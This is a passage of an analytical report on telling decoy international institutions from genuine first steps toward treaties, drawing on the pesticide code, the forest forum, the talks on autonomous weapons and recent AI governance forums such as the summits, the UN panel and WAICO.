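Cutting the clause weakened the code, and some exporting countries no doubt preferred that. But the countries that wanted the clause knew what they had given up, and they had their claim to it written into the conference report. A researcher who compared only the drafts would miss this.

A state that cites an existing body is also easy to misread. In 1987 FAO's secretariat said that governments needed more time to see how the code worked before they amended it, and Lebanon wanted to leave the text as it was. The secretariat had specific objections, even though its position sounds like the excuse Dimitrov described on The Ecopolitics Podcast, that nothing more is needed. It thought that requiring consent might conflict with world trade rules, which allowed import restrictions only if they applied equally to all exporters.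 It also had results from a voluntary trial scheme that the Netherlands had invited 160 countries to join. Only 19 wanted the part that required their consent. Exporters sent eight notifications in a year, and had to send reminders for five of them before they got an answer.

Venezuela replied that eight notifications were no reason to reject the principle. It was probably right, but the secretariat's doubts were reasonable. A request for more time is more suspicious when the same speaker repeats it after that time has passed and offers no new evidence.

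A mandate can also grow without giving a body any more power. The United Nations (2006) agreed on "additional principal functions" for the forest arrangement, so the forum would count as a first step on a literal reading of the sign, even though governments kept the arrangement voluntary. The sign is more useful if it counts only revisions that let the body do something a reluctant government could not simply ignore.

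Repetition alone is weak evidence that an institution is empty. A body with real powers can also produce the same text every year if its members are deadlocked, so its mandate needs checking too.

Falling demand for a treaty is the most direct sign that a body is forestalling one, but it is also the hardest sign to use, because campaigners lose interest for many reasons, including recessions and newer issues. A fall that begins soon after the body is created suggests that the body contributed to it, especially if former supporters say that the body made a treaty unnecessary. A similar fall in demand for a treaty on a comparable problem that has no such body would suggest another cause.

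### Signs of a first step

The opposite signs are dated reviews with triggers, growing duties, spending on inspection or measurement, and use of the body by treaty supporters.

A review date forces governments to discuss a subject, but not to act on it. A trigger specifies in advance what happens if some condition is met. The forest resolution had review dates but no trigger. ECOSOC decided to review the arrangement after five years but did not specify what would follow from a bad result.

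The voluntary chemicals procedure had a trigger for adding pesticides, so no conference had to approve each one. FAO's *Major Trends and Policies in Food and Agriculture* (1989), the record of the next conference, describes how it would work. FAO would begin with pesticides that ten or more countries had banned or severely restricted, then take those with five to nine such countries, and finally those with one to four. Once FAO had cleared this backlog, a single country's decision to ban a pesticide for health or environmental reasons would be enough to add it. In this respect the voluntary procedure was stronger than the treaty that replaced it, which needs consensus to add a chemical.

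Growing duties are good evidence of a first step if they fall on the states that resisted them. Under the 1985 code, an exporting country had to provide information about a banned pesticide. The 1989 version added that exporters should respect the importing country's decision, and the treaty made this compulsory. Longer reports or more meetings would not count, because they place very little burden on a reluctant state.

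Governments that want a body only for show have little reason to pay for measurement, particularly if the results could embarrass them. FAO surveyed developing countries on the code within two years and found that only 43 percent of those that replied had a national procedure for handling the notices they were supposed to receive. For the consent procedure, the UN Environment Programme was to run a computer database linked to FAO, and experts reviewed a guidance document on each pesticide. Spending can be a misleading sign, though, because a rich founder could pay for a little monitoring to make a decoy credible, and a genuine body may lack money.

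If treaty supporters use the body to advance their cause, they do not regard it as an obstacle. Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela and Zambia proposed adding a consent clause to the code, and the Nordic countries, Brazil and Kenya backed them. Venezuela told the 1987 conference that the countries asking for consent were the code's strongest supporters. In the forest talks, by contrast, treaty supporters feared a capable forum and tried to keep it weak. Supporters can be wrong about their own interests, so this sign is better evidence of how they saw the body than of where it will lead.

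### Why the signs differ in weight

A sign is useful only if it is more common among decoys than among honest first steps. Voluntary reporting hardly helps, because almost every weak body has some form of it, whatever its founders wanted. The forest forum relied on it, but so did the pesticide code. FAO (1985) asked governments to work with its director-general to monitor how well the code was working, and the director-general would report from time to time.

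The weight of a sign can be expressed as the chance of seeing it if the body is a decoy, divided by the chance of seeing it if the body is a first step. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier odds that the body is a decoy by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the sign. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

Suppose that, where there is active demand for a treaty, a quarter of weak bodies are decoys. The starting odds that such a body is a decoy are then 1 to 3, or about 0.33.

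| Evidence | Chance if decoy | Chance if first step | Ratio | New odds | Probability of a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.33 | 25% |
| A founder opposed a treaty | 60% | 15% | 4 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Reporting is voluntary | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 62% |
| The founders repeatedly cite the body to block stronger proposals | 50% | 10% | 5 | 8 | 89% |

Voluntary reporting is the most common sign in the table but the weakest evidence that a body is a decoy. Repeated blocking is the strongest evidence, even though it appears in only half of the decoys, because it is rare among genuine first steps. One good record of who proposed the body may therefore add more to the case for a decoy than a list of every weakness in its mandate.

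The high ratio for blocking applies only if the institution's founders do the blocking. In 2014 the United States and Britain cited the UN's Guiding Principles on business when they argued against a treaty, but an independent scholar had written the Principles, so the two governments' speeches are weak evidence of his intentions.

The result also depends heavily on the starting odds, which nobody knows. If only one weak body in ten is a decoy, the same evidence gives odds of 24 to 9 that the body in question is a decoy, a probability of 73 percent.

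Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signs are independent, and they are not. A government that opposed a treaty and proposed a forum will probably mention the forum whenever the treaty comes up, whether or not it planned to. If opponents who helped to found a body later cite it in 60 percent of decoys and 30 percent of first steps, the ratio is 2 instead of 5, and the final probability is 76 percent instead of 89. Deleted powers, a vague text and repetitive outputs overlap even more, and counting them as three separate signs would be a mistake, because a body without powers has little to decide.

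Even if the 89 percent figure were correct, it would be the probability that somebody intended the body as a decoy, not that the body prevented a treaty.

### The forest forum and the chemicals procedure compared

| Sign | Forest forum | Chemicals procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Live demand for binding rules | Yes, though many campaigners opposed a treaty | Partly before 1992, clearly afterwards |
| Opponents proposed the body | Yes in Dimitrov's account, though many others wanted one | No |
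| Negotiators deleted powers | Yes, on both sides | Yes, but the main clause came back |
| Text defers negotiation | Yes, for up to five years | Members deferred the consent clause, not a treaty |
| States cite the body to block more | Dimitrov says so, with few public examples | FAO's secretariat asked for time in 1987 and lost |
| Outputs repeat themselves | Mostly | No |
| Mandate never grows | It gained functions but hardly any power | It gained duties and then became a treaty |
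| Demand for a treaty falls | Somewhat, for unclear reasons | No, it rose |
| First-step signs | Dated reviews without triggers | All four |

The list separates the two bodies fairly well. In both cases governments had put off the hardest question, and the clearest difference is what they did when a deadline arrived. In 1987, two years after leaving consent out of the code, FAO's members decided to put it in, against the secretariat's advice. By 1989 the United States, Canada and Australia all supported the detailed procedure. According to the Rotterdam Convention's history, FAO and the UN Environment Programme received mandates to negotiate a treaty in 1994 and 1995, and governments finished it two years before the Rio deadline.

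At the forest forum's five-year review in May 2005, delegates could agree only in principle to negotiate the terms of a voluntary code or similar understanding at a later date, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 May 2005* (2005). They had postponed the question again, and it now concerned a voluntary agreement rather than a treaty.

But this is a weak test of the list, because the signs came partly from these two cases, and a list made from two examples will nearly always tell them apart. A fair test would use institutions that were not used to make the list, and judges who did not know how each one had ended.

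Repetition, growth and falling demand take years to appear, but campaigners and governments need to decide at the start whether to accept a body. In November 1985 the pesticide code would have looked rather like a decoy, because it was voluntary, left governments to monitor themselves, and lacked the clause most members wanted.

Suppose, again with invented ratios, that the clause's deletion is twice as likely if the code was a decoy than if it was a first step, its postponement 1.5 times as likely, and voluntary reporting 1.2 times as likely. Starting from 1 to 3, the odds of a decoy rise to 1.2 to 1, or 55 percent. But the code was proposed in 1981 by FAO's director-general, not by an opponent of binding rules. In the example above, 40 percent of decoys and 85 percent of first steps lack a founder who opposed a treaty, a ratio of 0.47, which lowers the probability to 36 percent. So early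 on, it helps more to know who proposed a body than to read its text closely, though 36 percent would still have left an observer unsure.

The calculation also leaves out bodies that governments create to save face after failed talks. Such a body is neither a decoy nor a first step, but it would probably have a vague mandate, lack powers and hold repetitive sessions. Many of the forest forum's backers seem to have wanted it to save face. The best evidence that a body is a decoy rather than a face-saver is that treaty opponents proposed it while a treaty still seemed possible, and that they kept using it against later proposals.

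Anyone who used the list to predict the climate panel's results would have been misled. Part of the American government proposed the panel to gain time, so the first sign was partly present, and suspicion about motives would have been justified. But governments signed a climate convention four years after the panel first met.

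## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons test the list of signs more fairly than the forest or chemical cases do, because the list came from other cases and nobody yet knows how these talks will end. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Most now want binding rules, but several military powers do not. In November 2026, governments agreed to keep working for two more years.

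The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia or the United States, can stop a new protocol. They adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003 but have not restricted any other type of weapon since 1996.

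Parties to the CCW can adopt binding protocols, so it is not an empty institution. Its expert group on autonomous weapons can only make recommendations. Taken alone, the group would fit the definition of an empty institution, but so would any committee that drafts a treaty for others to adopt. It makes more sense to ask what the group's mandate allows it to prepare.

### Twelve years of mandates

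France proposed the first informal meetings, which began in 2014. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. After a week of talks among 88 states in August 2018, the group recommended only that the talks continue, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. In 2019 states agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. One of them, which Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* quotes, is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

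The group's task has changed several times:

| Year | Task of the expert group | Legal form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Explore "options for an outcome" | Open |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open, with the existing protocols as an example |
| 2023 | "Formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument" | "Without prejudging its nature" |
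| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus within two years | The experts will recommend one in 2028 |

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, criticized each version of the mandate. Its statement *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* called the 2021 mandate ambiguous and a disgrace. Its *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* said the next mandate would tie states to a low level of ambition for three years.

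The group did produce a draft in those three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a text that delegates revised over two and a half years, and the group adopted it by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. He described the text to a preparatory meeting a week later, and his remarks appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons, requires enough human judgement and control to comply with the law of armed conflict, and sets out measures on risk and accountability.

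States cut a good deal from the text in the last days of negotiation. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". Human Rights Watch still thought it was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

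### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and this prevented the parties from adopting an agenda. Six hours of private consultations did not resolve the matter, according to AFP's account in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia had raised the same objection in 2023, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that states then held their whole annual meeting informally. The 2026 dispute kept the conference from reviewing the convention at all.

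Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a new protocol and finishing within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. Russia saw no need for new restrictions. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles, chiefly because they did not want the result to be binding.

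RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, though HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts. Anonymous diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately stalled and did not act in good faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. The diplomats may have had their own reasons for blaming Russia, but the fight over observers supports their account.

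On 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would work through 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The group will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument.

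Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding treaty within the year. According to A News, she said a binding result was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners were harsher, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, as saying the decision meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

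Journalists also disagreed about what had happened. ABC Color reported that the parties had opened formal negotiations, while Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that they had failed to launch them. Nakamitsu's view falls between these two accounts: in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, she says the work will require intensive negotiations even though the mandate does not say so explicitly.

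### Did 163 states call for a treaty?

The Red Cross urged governments to act on a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The figure comes from a vote on 29 October 2026 in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. AFP also reported 163 votes in favour, with five states against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstaining, among them China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

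The figure of 163 states overstates support for a binding protocol. Only 128 states belong to the CCW, so at least 35 of the 163 have no say in its decisions. A government can also vote for a general resolution in New York and then prefer a voluntary text in Geneva. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that had spoken in favour of a treaty, according to an explainer by A News. About 100 is therefore a better estimate of support for a treaty than 163, and it is still a large majority of the states that have taken a position.

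### A better paragraph than the forest one

The new mandate resembles the forest paragraph of February 2000 in some ways. Delegates settled both in the early morning, after disputes over whether to mention treaty negotiations. Each text left the legal form open, set a date by which experts or delegates should return to the question, and allowed both camps to claim progress.

The forest forum was several steps away from a treaty, but the weapons experts have to write the instrument. They already have a draft that every party, including Russia and the United States, accepted in September, and they report to a conference that can turn their text into binding law. Their deadline is two years away, compared with five for the forum.

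Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" probably matters less than the coverage suggested. The Human Rights Council used "elaborate" in 2014 to start talks on a treaty for multinational companies, and its meaning was clear because the next words were "an international legally binding instrument". The weapons mandate lacks the words "legally binding". Its reference to how humanitarian law applies is also a concession to opponents. A document that restates existing law and adds some good practices would fulfil the mandate without prohibiting anything.

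The consensus rule is another weakness, and the forest forum's founding text had no such rule. If the experts cannot agree on a recommendation in 2028, the parties can extend the mandate again, as they have done before.

### The case that existing law is enough

The opponents mainly argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The Russian official Konstantin Vorontsov told the conference that these rules apply fully and need no modernisation or adaptation, according to Kommersant. The United States would rather rely on testing, legal reviews of new weapons and procedures for their use. Israel argues that a weapon's lawfulness depends on the circumstances of its use and the part people play in it, not on autonomy alone. All three also think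 autonomy could make attacks more precise.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Moscow opposes premature prohibitions but not rules in general. Moscow fears that a ban aimed at "killer robots" would also cover highly automated systems that armies already use. He thinks states should agree on what they are regulating before they set a date for signing. This is a fair concern, since air defences may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can approve each shot. It has become less convincing since September, when Russia accepted a text describing the weapons at issue.

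The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replies that the existing rules are hard to follow with a weapon whose effects nobody can predict. Its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* argues that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike. A commander who does not know that cannot easily judge whether the harm to civilians will be proportionate. Austria worries that each country will otherwise interpret the law in its own way. The opponents could answer both objections by spelling out what existing law requires of an autonomous weapon, but in September they removed the words on predictability and reliability, which would have spelled out some of those requirements.

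Kozyulin also warned against repeating the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which he considers a diplomatic success that changed little in practice. A treaty may not restrain the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons if the main producers of those weapons refuse to join. This is the strongest objection to a treaty, and Drezner's theory of sham standards would support it. It is weaker as an argument against negotiating, because the states that raise it could solve the problem by joining.

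### Applying the signs

The talks could be a decoy, since there is certainly demand for binding rules, but opponents of a treaty did not found them. France proposed the original meetings to explore a new subject, and treaty supporters were as eager as anyone to hold them. The 2026 mandate is a compromise between the seven countries' proposal and the American one. Its timetable is closer to what the seven wanted, but it does not specify legal force, which suits the United States.

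Negotiators deleted provisions from the draft, and this is better documented than in the forest case because observers named the states responsible. The deletions removed rules from the draft and did not reduce the group's powers, so they are evidence that opponents wanted a weak instrument, but they do not show that the group is empty. The mandate also defers the decision on a treaty, but any interpretation of the mandate has to account for the deadline, which governments may miss.

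Russia provides the best evidence of a decoy. At the preparatory meeting in September, it called the CCW the best possible place for the subject, said that discussing it anywhere else would be counterproductive, and asked that the expert group "remain a forum for discussions". These positions would confine the issue to a body where Russia has a veto and keep that body from writing rules. Russia took them before the new mandate existed, so they are better evidence of intent than an excuse invented afterwards would be. Britain also called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, but it wanted "meaningful progress" there, and several treaty supporters would say the same. Praise for the forum is therefore poor evidence of a decoy unless the same government also wants to keep the forum weak.

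The remaining signs mostly point the other way. The experts' decisions include repeated extensions, but the group has also gone from a list of principles to a draft instrument, and its mandate has grown. Twelve years of talks have evidently not persuaded governments that someone is dealing with the problem, since support for a treaty has risen from the 68 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in 2021 to about a hundred. In the First Committee, 161 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots) and 163 in 2026.

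The group shows only some of the signs of a first step toward a treaty. Treaty supporters use it and want its text as the basis for negotiations. There is a date for the next decision but no trigger. No state has taken on a duty that could grow, and nobody is inspecting or measuring anything. The chemicals procedure had all of these signs by its fourth year.

The talks therefore look less like a decoy than the forest forum did in 2000. One powerful member appears to want to use them as a decoy, and the consensus rule gives it a good chance of succeeding, but most of the other members are trying to use them to produce a treaty.

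### Ottawa, Oslo and a treaty without the opponents

States have twice avoided the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa of governments that supported a ban, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign one by the end of 1997. They negotiated outside the UN under rules that allowed a vote, so no opponent had a veto. That December, 122 states signed the treaty.

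The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. When the CCW's 2006 review conference did not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway announced its own talks. These talks, known as the Oslo process, began in February 2007 and produced a finished text by May 2008, which 94 states signed that December. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch was presumably referring to this process when she said in November 2026 that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

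The Oslo process also changed what happened in the CCW. In November 2007, while the rival talks were under way, the CCW's parties told their experts to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. Some of those parties refused the word "negotiate" in 2026. By 2011 the CCW had a draft protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states rejected it because they feared it would make newer ones look acceptable. They also had less need of it because they already had a stronger treaty.

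Both treaties influenced some governments that stayed out. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines for three decades, then sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Treaty members have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. Russia, which also stayed out, has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. So a treaty can achieve a lot without the great powers, but its members are most likely to leave when they expect to fight one of them.

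States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are also legally free to negotiate one wherever they like. The General Assembly could start talks by majority vote, just as it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after a few states had blocked consensus. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as a possible alternative.

A treaty would be politically harder to achieve than before. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined both earlier treaties, but in 2026 they were reportedly among the governments that preferred a non-binding text. Without them, a treaty would consist mainly of states that do not build advanced autonomous weapons. These weapons are also harder to stigmatise than landmines, which are easy to recognise. A software change can allow a drone that once needed a person's approval to attack without it, and outsiders might never learn which version was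 running when the drone killed someone.

The new mandate gives hesitant governments another reason to wait, since they can say the experts should finish first. Similar delays have happened before. In December 2021 Stop Killer Robots thought a process outside the CCW was "now likely" and looked like the only way forward. The General Assembly arranged talks in New York in 2025 that included all states, but five years after that prediction, treaty supporters were again asking the CCW for permission to negotiate. They probably stayed in the CCW because they wanted a treaty that Russia and the United States would join. If so, the CCW delayed a treaty partly because they hoped it would produce one that included those two countries.

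## AI summits and intergovernmental forums

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI, but they have no negotiating group for frontier AI like the one drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. In 2025 and 2026 they also created a UN scientific panel, a yearly UN discussion, a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, and a US-China dialogue. No published text gives any of these the power to bind a government or an AI developer. Even so, most are poor candidates for decoys, because the government that most opposes international rules on AI has publicly rejected them.

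### Who wants binding rules?

Until 2026, most of the pressure for a treaty came from outside government. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced bans on certain AI behaviors and uses. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

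Governments made similar demands a year later. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Four days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. Like the 1985 ozone convention, the new convention would be binding but could start with little more than general aims.

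In November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* that he wanted the framework in place by 2027 with independent oversight. Like the forest negotiators' "legal framework", his wording leaves open whether the result would be a treaty.

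On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told parliament that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester" accord on keeping AI under human control. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan listed the accord's main elements: people must be able to intervene when a system departs from its goals, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to evaluate models, and governments should steer AI towards beneficial uses. Britain does not want to stop AI development. The accord is so far only a proposal.

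There is demand for binding rules, but only Singapore has clearly asked for a treaty. The 21 governments want mandatory testing, which national laws could achieve without a treaty. At the beginning of December, a month before the campaigners' deadline, governments were still discussing whether to start talks. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' speeches at the UN in September, but Aguirre (2026) added in *Statement* that the urgency required practical solutions.

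Whether a forum can fairly be called a decoy depends partly on when it was created. When Britain held the first AI summit in 2023, some campaigners wanted a treaty, but hardly any government was proposing one, so the hosts had little to forestall. Governments are now asking for binding rules, which a new forum could forestall.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no founding text. Each host chooses the guests, sets the agenda and drafts a declaration, so the series has no mandate that could grow or shrink. It is therefore empty by default, though it barely counts as an institution.

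| Summit | Main subject | What governments agreed | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | To identify shared risks and keep cooperating on them | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | To propose thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Economic opportunity, access and sustainability | General principles for open, inclusive and ethical AI | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain |
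| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access | Voluntary cooperation on spreading AI's benefits | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

At Bletchley, governments recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They came closest to making policy at Seoul, where ministers promised to develop proposals before the Paris summit on the level at which a model's risks would become severe, and 16 companies made their own pledges. A threshold agreed by governments would have given a later treaty something specific to enforce. Governments agreed on none in Paris, and so missed the one deadline that would have tested whether the summits were a first step towards a treaty.

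The United States and Britain gave different reasons for not signing in Paris. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

Both signed again in New Delhi, where the declaration was less demanding. More countries have signed since Bletchley, partly because hosts invited more of them and partly because almost any government can agree that more people should benefit from AI. By the New Delhi summit, safety was one topic among many. Chatham House described an agenda built around seven "chakras", including science and human capital. Indian officials expected 250,000 visitors. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

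National interests can explain this drift without a deliberate plan. India used its summit to promote its technology companies, and France hoped to do the same at its own summit. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Leicht argues that Britain lost control of the series because other governments began to care about AI and did not want to follow Britain's unusual focus on safety, which France then dropped from the agenda. On this account, the summits became weaker on risk because governments took more interest in AI.

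### What the summits are good for

The best argument for the summits is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a large group of experts who reviewed the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Without such a review, treaty negotiators would have to argue about the basic facts before they could discuss rules. Chatham House thinks that meetings led by scientists can make the subject less political and build trust between rival governments, but it notes that the United States did not back the report.

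The summits also brought officials into contact. American and Chinese representatives signed the same text on AI risk at Bletchley, which would have been hard to arrange in a smaller meeting. Hosting a summit forces a government to assign staff to a subject its foreign ministry may have ignored. Chatham House cites some experts' view that an imperfect summit is better than none, but expects smaller expert or regional meetings to produce solutions, which governments could then present at the large summits for wider adoption.

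Critics think the meetings have become a substitute for decisions. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, called them "AI summit pageantry" and worried that symbolic gestures hide the need for enforceable rules. Four months before the Paris meeting, she expected it to neglect safety in favour of business, and it did. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, wrote that many attendees saw the Paris meeting more as a trade show for promoting AI than as a forum for managing it.

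Csernatoni does not show that anyone designed the summits to prevent a treaty. She thinks some countries are rushing to avoid regulation, but she also considers voluntary commitments crucial in the early stages of regulating a technology. She wants summits to lead to binding agreements and complains that they have not. A summit that resembles a trade show would also make a poor decoy, because it would not reassure people that governments have dangerous AI under control. Bletchley's serious language about catastrophe made it much better suited to reassuring people, but its hosts had less reason to want a decoy.

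### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe a danger but not recommend a rule against it. Neither body covers military uses of AI.

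The Dialogue lets governments and others discuss AI governance for a few days each year, but it cannot adopt rules. Meetings are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. After the second meeting, its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Both bodies are therefore empty by the short definition. The review has a set date, but nothing in the text obliges governments to act on what they hear.

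The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, created in 1988, except that governments do not approve its reports line by line. The experts can therefore work faster and should be harder to censor, but a government can also ignore a report it did not help write.

The United States tried to stop the panel, but in February 2026 the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This opposition suggests that Washington was not looking for a harmless body to point to, since the panel would have served that purpose well.

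The UN may have chosen weak bodies because it could not get stronger ones. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that governments at a 2024 UN summit had no interest in anything ambitious and very little money. The UN bodies do include countries that other forums leave out. A 2024 UN review of seven major non-UN AI governance initiatives found that only the G7 countries took part in all seven, while about a hundred countries took part in none.

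Much may depend on who leads the UN after Guterres. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice critical for AI governance. A Secretary-General can keep a subject on the agenda, as Guterres did in Bridgetown, but cannot make governments negotiate.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. Founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and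 called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Chinese President Xi Jinping announced in 2023.

A binding agreement can create an organisation without giving it power over the subject it covers. The Shanghai government's summary, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), lists principles such as "extensive consultation" and "shared benefits", and aims such as promoting cooperation and steering AI in a safe and equitable direction. It does not mention any power to set standards, inspect developers or collect money. If the full agreement does not grant such powers either, the new organisation (WAICO) is an empty institution, even though a treaty created it.

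Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI initiatives shortly before the signing. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored how strongly each initiative's founding statement stressed certain principles and combined the scores in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

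They also scored each initiative from 0 to 1 on how open it was to all countries, and gave it a point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Initiative | Orientation | Openness to all countries | Organisational features (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Seoul summit | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
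| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine membership open to any state with an agenda centred on development. The index's design slightly favours development. If each principle counts for at most 1, an initiative that stressed all five equally would score +1 instead of 0. But WAICO's position doesn't depend on this bias, since it shares the highest score in the sample with a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies, which is open only to members.

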